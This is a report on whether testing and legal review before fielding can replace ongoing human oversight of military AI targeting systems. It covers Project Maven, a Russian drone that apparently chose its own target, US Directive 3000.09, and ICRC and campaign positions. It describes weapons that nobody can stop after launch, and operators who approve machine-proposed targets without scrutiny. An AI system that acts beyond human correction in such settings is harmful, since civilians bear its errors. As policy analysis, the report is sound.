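# Human oversight of military AI after deployment, and whether testing during development can replace it

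## The systems, the rules and the two meanings of "deployment"

Human oversight of military AI means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping software that helps choose or strike targets in war. Before such software enters service, armed forces test it, and many have lawyers assess it. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. States, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether work done before a system enters service can satisfy that requirement, or whether people must keep monitoring the system afterwards.

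Suppose an army's engineers train a program to find military trucks in drone video, and they train and test it on footage of desert roads. The program passes, the army's lawyers approve it, and units receive it in spring. In October a brigade in another country switches it on over farmland, where tractors are pulling loaded trailers at dusk. The test footage contained no tractors. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

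The case is invented, but Project Maven, the US Defense Department's main programme for applying AI to surveillance and targeting, had a mild form of the problem early on. Maven sent its first product, an algorithm that recognises objects in video from ScanEagle drones, to the Middle East in December 2017 after six months of research and development, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), the project's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, said that staff in Africa Command had retrained an algorithm six times in five days. He said an algorithm trained on data from one region might make "a few silly mistakes at first" in another, such as labelling a palm tree as a person. Floyd was talking about software for analysts who watch video, where a wrong label mostly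 wastes an analyst's attention, but the same mistake matters much more when the software proposes targets for attack.

### Fielding and use

In the invented case, "deployment" could mean the program's fielding, when it entered service in spring, or one use of it, when the brigade switched it on in October. An army fields a given version of a system once and may then use it thousands of times, in places and seasons that nobody anticipated.

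"Oversight after deployment" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean monitoring a system during its years in service or supervising an attack in the minutes after someone activates the weapon. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a similar distinction for civilian AI, using terms from the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems. "Provider runtime" runs from a system's first deployment to its retirement. "Deployer runtime" covers only the periods when the system is processing inputs for a particular user. That user's whole cycle of preparing, operating and inspecting the system falls within provider runtime. A person who reviews last week's errors is therefore working after fielding, even though the system is not in use at that moment.

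People who don't distinguish use from service can contradict each other in words while agreeing in substance. At the expert talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey said that references to human control in the group's text "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises an earlier draft from the same talks as placing obligations on states before they employ such a weapon and throughout its life cycle. Turkey was talking about use, and the draft's life-cycle clause is mostly about service. A state could accept both, for example by logging a weapon's errors for a decade without ever assigning anyone to watch an attack. A unit could also watch every attack closely and keep no record of what went wrong.

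### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Anews notes in an explainer on the talks that the person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes the targeting decisions.

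On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe the drone chose its own target. It had a camera but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A small Nvidia computer on board held terrain images for navigation, and code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. On this account, an operator programs the drone before launch to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and on the approach the drone picks the object to hit, such as a propane tank. If the investigators are right about the antenna, nobody could have called the drone off after launch.

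These findings come from one party to the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though its reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones. Weapons of this kind also seem to have appeared only recently in this war. A March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concluded that full autonomy did not then exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CSIS did find wide use of terminal guidance, in which an operator picks the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. CSIS put the hit rate of small piloted drones at 10 to 20 per cent without this help and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Such a drone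 does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system because a person has selected the target.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, which combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on troop positions. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which the system responded to an observed threat by comparing the available aircraft and munitions and presenting a commander with targeting options. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly relied on Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

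Here the human decision comes after the software's proposal and before the strike. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. They make it quickly, though. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. She also describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little insight into why the software had flagged them.

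### Distinction and the two bodies of rules

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it, capturing it or putting it out of action would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

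That last condition makes distinction harder than object recognition. A propane tank looks the same whether the station supplies an armoured column or commuters, and a station that fuelled the column on Monday may serve only commuters by Thursday. A classifier can therefore label every propane tank correctly without establishing whether an attack on any of them would be lawful.

The same gap can arise with people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The only survivor, a man named Barakat, said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon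 never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

Two bodies of rules bear on how a state meets the demands of distinction when it uses systems like these.

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before the state fields it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of armed conflict, requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. Reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. For an AI system, they depend on test results to decide this.

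Article 57 of the same treaty sets out precautions in attack. Those who plan, decide on or carry out a particular attack must verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful. These duties mostly require what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

The United States, Israel and Turkey, among others, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, although the rule of distinction binds them as customary law. The two sets of duties are also connected. Human Rights Watch points out that people who must verify a target and foresee an attack's effects need to know how their equipment will behave, and it treats the weapons review as one important way to find out. In the harvest case, the lawyers who approved the program and the officer who switched it on owed different duties, but the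 officer could hardly perform hers well without knowing that the test footage came from a desert.

### Three things called oversight

People use "human oversight" for at least three activities, each with its own object and its own moment.

Someone may approve a target beforehand, as the commander does when Maven presents its options. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. Military discussions commonly call this oversight, but Baum and Laux reserve that word for people who stand outside a process and can correct it. In their scheme, a required sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, so the targeter clicking "accept" still counts as one. They add that a person in the right position in the chain also needs the information, ability and authority to make that position effective.

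In attack-level monitoring, a person watches one attack while it can still be stopped. Baum and Laux compare this to a switch. The attack goes ahead by default, and the person affects the outcome only by intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn mainly from civilian fields such as medicine, calls the equivalent "real-time oversight". It describes this as continuous monitoring with the power to halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs.

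System-level monitoring means that people track a fielded system's errors and changes over many uses. Gaube and colleagues describe "systemic oversight", which leads to retraining, redesign or changes in how people work with the system. They also describe a compliance layer, in which officials enforce legal and contractual obligations, for instance by ordering that a model be retrained after complaints. Maven had a simple version of system-level monitoring in 2018. C4ISRNET reported that an analyst who saw a wrong label could press a button marked "train AI", which captured the video frames on either side of the error. The team relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the algorithm, and a corrected version could be back in the field in about a day.

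The table applies the three activities to the systems described above.

| System | Approving a target beforehand | Attack-level monitoring | System-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | A commander approves the strike | Depends on the weapon that carries out the strike | Possible, if operators report errors and developers act on them |
| Drone with terminal guidance | An operator picks the target | Possible while the radio link lasts | Possible, from results over many flights |
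| Molniya drone at Zaporizhzhia | An operator picks the destination; the drone picks the object | None after launch, if the drone had no antenna | Possible only from evidence gathered after the strike |

None of these activities can replace the others. As Baum and Laux observe, a review held after a decision has taken effect can change only later decisions, so system-level monitoring can't help the people harmed by the error that reveals a fault. Through attack-level monitoring, an operator over the farmland who notices a tractor in time can save its driver, but she can't tell whether the mistake is a rare one or is happening to every brigade in the region unless someone collects the cases.

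Gaube and colleagues also say that the power to intervene depends on having enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it. The people in the two current examples each lacked a different one of these. At Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, the operator had no control once the drone was in the air. Manson's targeter had control over every proposal but could not see the reasons behind it.

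### The question

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked states whether people can in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". That is part of the full question, which separates fielding from use and the three activities from one another. Once a state has tested a targeting system, reviewed its legality and fielded it, does IHL, and the rule of distinction in particular, also require people to monitor each attack while they can still stop it, to monitor the system throughout its service, or both?

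One answer is that people can complete the necessary oversight before launch, through testing, legal review and a commander's decision about where, when and against what to use the system. A second is that people must keep supervising during use, because the facts that make a target lawful can change after the earlier checks are finished. The third is to spread oversight over the system's whole life, with duties at design, testing, fielding, use and review after an attack, so that it doesn't depend on any single stage.

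## The case that oversight can be completed before launch

Suppose a navy wants to destroy the air-defence radars on a small island whose civilians left months ago. Engineers have tested an autonomous drone against radars of that type, and against the ship and weather radars it might confuse with them. Lawyers have approved it for attacks on radars far from civilian traffic. A commander studies the latest reconnaissance, confines the drone to the island, sets it to attack only one kind of radar signal and gives it twenty minutes before it must ditch in the sea. Nobody monitors the drone after she launches it.

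People who think oversight can end at launch would say that the commander and her colleagues have already carried it out. They made their judgements when they had time to think, consult and check. Someone watching the drone's camera would know less about the island than the commander did when she planned the attack, and would have only seconds to act.

### The legal argument

International humanitarian law binds people and the parties to a conflict. A drone has no legal duties and can't stand trial, so the legal question is always whether those who planned, ordered and launched an attack did what the rules required of them. On this view, it doesn't matter whether they finished deciding an hour or a second before impact, provided they had good enough grounds.

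Eric Jensen, an American law professor and former army lawyer, defends this reading in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that the law requires an attack to comply with its rules, but does not require a human decision for each target. Michael Schmitt, another American scholar of the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that even a fully autonomous weapon needs people to program its limits and to decide to use it in a particular place.

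Two Dutch government advisory bodies described human control in the "wider loop" in their 2015 report *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. People exercise this control by setting the characteristics of the target and deciding to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards. The advisers still insisted on meaningful human control, but they thought people could exercise it before launch.

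The treaties' wording gives the argument some support, since no article mentions "human control". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, says several delegations made this point at the UN expert talks in March 2026. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present-day challenges, not whether its name already appears in IHL. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the UN text to restate existing rules and also clarify how they apply to these weapons.

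Pakistan's reply concerns what the law should become, so it doesn't rebut the claim about present law. But the phrase's absence from the treaties proves little by itself. The treaties don't mention weapons reviews for software or test data either, and lawyers still derive duties about both from the general rules. The main dispute is about what those rules imply, including the rule that an attack must be cancelled if it turns out to be unlawful.

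The idea of feasible precautions gives the early view stronger support, since nobody can supervise a drone that is out of contact. But Schmitt accepted that a commander may use an autonomous weapon only if no other available system would achieve the same military aim with less harm to civilians. That condition could require her to choose a drone with an operator, if she has one that will work.

### What governments have said

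On 4 September 2026, just before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey made several reservations, including that it did not read the UN text as requiring constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, an unofficial record generated by speech-recognition software, Turkey held that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. It took the passages that use "must" to restate duties each state already has, and did not accept them as customary law binding on states outside Additional Protocol I.

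Turkey also understood one paragraph to permit "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The island attack would fit that description, but Turkey's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are much less contentious than choosing targets. Turkey rejected only the reading that direct control must be constant and cover every phase of use, so its statement leaves room for a good deal of monitoring.

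At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate called human control over how these weapons function an important element in complying with IHL. He added that its forms and methods should be "left up to states to decide", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an unofficial, machine-made transcript. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

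A state that accepts Russia's position could therefore supervise every attack or none. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If each government defines control for itself, other governments have no common standard for judging whether it has exercised any.

The United States objected to the word "control". Varella reports that in March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak to protect civilians. The wording matters because a person can complete a judgement before launch, and others can assess her good faith from what she knew then, whereas "control" more naturally suggests that she can still affect what happens after launch.

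Israel made a similar case at UN talks in the mid-2010s. It argued that people apply their judgement during a weapon's research, programming, testing, review and approval, and again when they decide to use it, and that the weapon then operates as they designed it to. Its argument thus relied on the people who decide to use the weapon as well as on engineers and lawyers.

Other governments have taken positions that are compatible with early oversight without endorsing it for every weapon. In the week of 31 August 2026, the United Kingdom told the expert group that measures of control can operate at different points in the chain of command. Ukraine said that judgement and control "can vary depending on the circumstances", and it wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Both statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*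 (2026), again an unofficial machine transcript. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes British policy as calling for "context-appropriate human involvement". By that standard, the island attack might need no observer, while an attack in a town might need several.

### When the link fails

The practical argument is that human control after launch depends on a radio link and enough people. Most uncrewed systems need a continuous connection to an operator, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains, and jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break it. A typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one small video-piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, so an army that wants to use thousands of drones at once would struggle to find a crew for each.

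A commander who launches an attack that will be lawful only if someone can later correct it is therefore gambling that the connection will hold. Advocates of early oversight conclude that she should launch only if she would accept the weapon finishing the attack alone. If the island attack meets that test, a working link may still be useful, but the lawfulness of her decision doesn't depend on it.

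A link that lets an operator stop the weapon may also let an enemy who breaks into it do the same, or worse. Late corrections can be dangerous too. Suppose planners have timed and angled a missile's impact so that the blast falls away from a nearby house. An operator who sees a person on the road and diverts the missile in its last seconds may send it into a building that nobody assessed. An operator may also misread the situation and call off a lawful strike on a launcher that is about to fire at a town.

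These examples show that intervention can do harm, but not how often it does. A diversion that endangers one house must be weighed against those that save a tractor driver. The examples also count only against particular interventions, and a well-designed system might offer the operator a safe place to send the missile.

The possibility of jamming also doesn't justify going without a communications link when one would work. An army that buys a drone with no antenna has chosen to make supervision impossible, so it must justify that choice and can't just cite the impossibility as a fact of war. Heavy jamming may be a good enough reason, but saving the cost of an antenna probably isn't.

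The CSIS paper favours faster adoption of autonomy but still recommends systematic analysis after missions, so that forces learn how a system behaves and where it fails. In this report's terms, its approach would give up much attack-level monitoring but keep system-level monitoring.

### What US policy requires before and after fielding

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, turns much of the early approach into procedure. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies heavily on development assurance, the confidence engineers gain before fielding through testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also sets duties that apply after fielding.

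| Stage | Who acts | Main requirements for an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; confirm a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | The Vice Chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different | Confirm realistic testing, adequate training, a legal review, and a plan for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
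| In use | Commanders and operators | Use the weapon as people tested and approved it, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war |
| During its years in service | The service that owns the weapon, with senior testing officials | Collect data, look for changes in the weapon or its surroundings, and test again where necessary |

The directive does not require a person to watch each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator once activated, and weapons with a supervising operator are only one type. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break off or get more input from its operator. If jamming has cut the link, it can only break off, so engineers have to design the weapon to stop on its own.

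*Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, reads more into the standard, taking "appropriate" judgement to mean that commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and its ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. But withdrawing a faulty model of drone from service is different from stopping a particular drone that is already approaching a village. The definition of an autonomous weapon would make little sense if operators had to be able to stop every such weapon after launch.

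The department does exempt certain defensive weapons from the senior approvals if an operator supervises them during use and they attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. The exemption requires all of these features together, so it doesn't show how much weight officials give to supervision alone. Still, it suggests that they regard checks before fielding and supervision during use as partial substitutes.

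The directive also offers a defence against the harvest case, in which a brigade took software tested on desert roads and used it over farmland. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so a defender of early oversight can argue that the brigade broke the rules and that the case is not evidence against them. That is a fair answer if the brigade knew what the tests had covered. It is weaker where nobody has realised that a difference between the test conditions and the conditions of use matters, which is one reason testing has limits and the directive requires monitoring after fielding.

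Early oversight also depends on people doing the work thoroughly. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Under the memo, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises, lawyers should complete their reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

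Fast reviews may be adequate for a weapon that shoots at small drones, and delay leaves soldiers exposed when drones are killing them. But if all the checks happen before launch, no later check can catch an error that a hurried reviewer misses.

The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that it was last revised in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but in early October the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

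The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires that AI systems in national security be controllable. It defines this as people being able to observe how a system works and what results, and to correct problems when necessary. This doesn't settle whether someone must be able to correct an attack in progress, since fixing a fault before the next mission is also corrective action. But it is hard to claim that the US government thinks nobody needs to pay attention to a system after it is fielded.

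NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine foresees a further shift, from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then do less before an action and more during it, the opposite of what happened in the island attack. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

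### Contracts with AI companies

The directive also matters to companies, because their contracts may refer to it. The Pentagon now requires vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026. Under its reported wording, quoted by Varella, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

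That clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The department's main policy directive refers to human judgement and allows autonomous weapons that pass its tests and reviews, so in practice the clause leaves much of the oversight to checks before fielding. If the department rewrites the directive, the clause's effect could change without any change to the contract.

Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". Varella reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal by saying that frontier AI systems are not reliable enough for such weapons and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers doesn't yet exist. Someone who believes oversight can be completed before launch could accept the point about reliability and respond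 with better models and harder tests, but better test scores alone would not address the lack of oversight.

A vendor is also in a poor position to supervise a system after delivery. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which US forces depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle. It also means a company that learned of a dangerous fault could warn the government but couldn't switch the system off on its own.

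### The missile that cannot be recalled

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can stop after firing, such as artillery shells and many missiles. Suppose a commander verifies that a building is an enemy headquarters and fires a missile that will take ten minutes to arrive. If a school bus pulls up in the ninth minute, she can't prevent the explosion. Few lawyers would call the attack unlawful for that reason alone, provided she took feasible precautions before firing.

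The argument from missiles can then run as follows:

1. It can be lawful to launch a missile that nobody can recall.
2. So IHL does not require, for every attack, that a person be able to intervene until impact.
3. An autonomous weapon out of contact resembles the missile in this respect.
4. So the inability to intervene does not by itself make its use unlawful.

The argument refutes the claim that every lawful attack needs a live link to a human, but it doesn't show that an autonomous weapon shares the other features that made the missile lawful.

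The usual reply is that the person who fires the missile knows the target, the place and the time, and has checked that particular building. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may know only a description of the target, such as "tanks of this model", and the area the weapon will search. She hasn't verified the object it strikes, because she doesn't know which object that will be.

US policy also distinguishes missiles from autonomous weapons, even though the US government's preferred wording suits early oversight. The glossary to Directive 3000.09 classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including some that lock on to a target after launch. To qualify, crews must follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model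 of tank. The chair of the UN talks recorded much the same distinction on 4 September, according to the unofficial transcript.

Defenders of early oversight can answer that the difference shrinks as a commander tightens the limits. On the island, every radar that emits the chosen signal belongs to the enemy's air defences. The commander doesn't know which radar the drone will hit, but she has good evidence that any radar it could attack would be a lawful target. Since what matters is whether the target is lawful, she is in the same position as the person who fired at the headquarters.

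Time matters as much as area. Suppose a road is free of civilians at launch, and civilian vehicles that the weapon would mistake for military ones arrive at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a twenty-minute flight is about 3 per cent. If the weapon searches for six hours, the chance is about 45 per cent. The software and its test score are the same in both cases, but in the second the commander's knowledge of the road has gone out of date. That seldom happens during a ten-minute missile flight, which is partly why people accept that they can't recall the missile.

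Tight limits on a strike are not enough if nobody has established what is inside them. According to the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the operator had limited the drone to a single petrol station and left it to choose an object there. He needed to know whether the station was a military objective and who would be at the pumps when the drone arrived.

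## The case that people must keep supervising during use

People who want supervision to continue during use think that nobody can fully judge an attack like the one at Zaporizhzhia before launch, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation whose mission includes promoting IHL, makes a detailed legal case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Its position is more qualified than the phrase "human control" suggests, and campaigners want to go further on some points.

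### Facts that change after launch

Some military objectives keep that status longer than others. A warship or military radar is a military objective by nature and will usually still be one in an hour. A hotel that becomes one because troops are staying there stops being one when they leave.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus. An attacker may treat the bus as a military objective while it is carrying soldiers, but not once it has returned to purely civilian use. If a weapon's target profile is a vehicle's shape or heat signature, the bus matches it whether it is carrying soldiers or commuters.

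A person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. States also disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists the United States and Canada among those that take it as a wish to negotiate, and France and Belgium among those that take it as surrender. Motive can matter too. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the theft lasts.

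Correct recognition doesn't make the attack lawful in any of these cases, but a person watching the video wouldn't necessarily do better. She can't see the thief's motive and may not be able to see who is on the bus. Supervision helps most when the supervisor has information that the weapon lacks, such as a radio call from an observer who saw the soldiers get off. It also helps when she sees enough to have doubts, because she can hold fire while she finds out more.

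### When the judgement has to be made

The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon must make her legal judgement when she activates it, rather than when a target appears, even though she probably won't know what it will strike. Only people can make that judgement, and after activation the weapon strikes without further human approval. She must therefore satisfy herself beforehand that every strike it could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for any relevant change she can reasonably foresee.

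Up to this point the ICRC agrees with people who think oversight can end at launch. But it thinks a commander can assess every possible strike only if strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small. It also says that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues during the attack.

The continuing duty to supervise addresses risks that a commander cannot foresee when setting the limits on an attack. In the island attack, she could plan around a supply ferry that calls every Friday, but she could hardly plan for a family that lands in a rowing boat and shelters beside a radar. The radar would still be a military objective, but the expected harm to the family might make the attack disproportionate, and only someone still watching could act on that.

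In a May 2025 statement to the UN group, Human Rights Watch (2025) said people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Its example was proportionality, which requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage while circumstances are changing quickly. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC proposes, the launch decision is already part of the attack. The statement gave no time limit, but a launch twenty minutes before impact might satisfy Human Rights Watch, while one six hours before probably would not.

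### Responsibility

Another argument is that someone must be able to answer for what happens. Panama told the UN group that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon broke the law, according to the unofficial United Nations transcript. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

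This goes too far as a general claim. A court could hold a commander responsible for launching a weapon recklessly even if she had no control over it afterwards. The argument is stronger if she launched the drone carefully, but the soldiers then left the bus and the drone hit it anyway. If nobody was supervising the drone, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

The law already tolerates that outcome in the case of the missile and the school bus. However, an army that launches thousands of weapons, each searching for hours, can expect such accidents regularly, even if it can't predict any one of them. Supervision would give someone the knowledge and power to prevent some of them. But if the supervisor had only two seconds and a blurred picture, supervision would obscure who was responsible, since she might be blamed for a decision that other people had really made.

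### What the ICRC would prohibit and limit

The ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits to autonomous weapons, and since 2021 it has called for legally binding rules. It wants two prohibitions, and restrictions on those weapons that remain lawful. The table applies these proposed rules to the island attack, in which nobody monitored the drone after launch.

| ICRC recommendation | When people act on it | The island attack |
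|---|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain | Design, legal review and before launch | Passes if the tests were good enough |
| Prohibit weapons that target people | Design and before launch | Passes, because the drone targets radars |
| Attack only military objectives by nature | Before launch | Passes |
| Limit the duration, area and scale of use, including the number of strikes | Before launch | Time and area have limits; the commander should also cap the strikes |
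| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Before launch | Doubtful if the residents' empty houses are still there |
| Ensure that a person can supervise, intervene and deactivate in time, as far as feasible | Design and during use | Fails if a working link was feasible |
| Where that isn't feasible, fit a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon | Design | Passes only if ditching in the sea makes the drone harmless |

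Most of the ICRC's proposed rules take effect before launch, and it treats supervision as an addition to these advance limits. For example, a commander who watched her drone closely would still break the rules if she sent it to look for lorries repurposed for military use in a town.

The scope of the first prohibition is unclear. The ICRC's main worry is a system that keeps learning after activation, so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. But its final recommendations give weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictability, without limiting this to systems that keep learning after activation. Read literally, this could cover a drone with an ordinary image classifier trained and frozen before fielding. Such a classifier can be opaque, but it doesn't change in flight, and how well users can predict its behaviour depends partly on testing.

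In the August 2026 working paper, the ICRC accepted the UN group's draft as a basis for negotiations. It asked states to keep the draft's requirement of human judgement and control and its provisions on testing in realistic and variable conditions. It proposed adding the ban on weapons that target people, and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, which earlier drafts had contained.

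The working paper does not ask for someone to watch every weapon continuously. At the talks, the ICRC's delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The delegate also pointed out that two of the draft's four control measures require only that a user be able to do certain things. These appear to be the measures on operating limits and on deactivation. A commander could comply with the deactivation measure by having a switch, even if she never needed to use it, although a switch is of little use to someone who isn't receiving any information.

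### What the campaigners want

Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty, as does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society groups that it co-founded. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked for bans on weapons that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

The second ban could cover weapons that the ICRC's proposals would allow. The ICRC's test is whether users can predict a weapon's effects, so a very predictable drone with no radio link might pass it. The same drone would pass the Human Rights Watch test only if a careful, well-informed launch counts as meaningful control. Human Rights Watch accepts that control need not be absolute, but it has also said that a kill switch's usefulness depends on how much time an operator has to press it.

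Human Rights Watch distrusts arguments based on places like the empty island. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, used to say that they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert. States that had them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This history is a reason to doubt that a treaty could rely on commanders to use a weapon only where it is safe, though it doesn't make an attack on an empty island unlawful.

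Stop Killer Robots also demands a ban on weapons that target people. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March talks, it argued that engineers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, so these weapons would reproduce racism and other prejudices when they kill. It also said that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called on states to negotiate a treaty within one year, in any workable forum.

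The two organisations also demand an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". This would cover decision-support systems such as Maven. Human Rights Watch joined the call in a June 2026 briefing, which expressly excludes autonomous weapons because the organisation wants a separate treaty for those.

Requiring a human to decide would change little here, since a human already does. The concern is that the human decides too fast, about too many targets, and with too much trust in the machine. Human Rights Watch would lift the moratorium only once states had set rules and safeguards that, among other things, keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities and prevent the automation of life-and-death decisions in practice. Systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and militaries would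 have to stop using data that is unreliable or was gathered in breach of human rights. The organisation adds that an army that chooses a fast method of attack can't use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

Much depends on the words "as the basis". An analyst who uses software to search hours of video and then checks each truck against independent intelligence could say that the intelligence was the basis for her decision, but the targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" could not. The moratorium is also a proposal for new policy, so its supporters don't need to show that every such use of AI is unlawful today.

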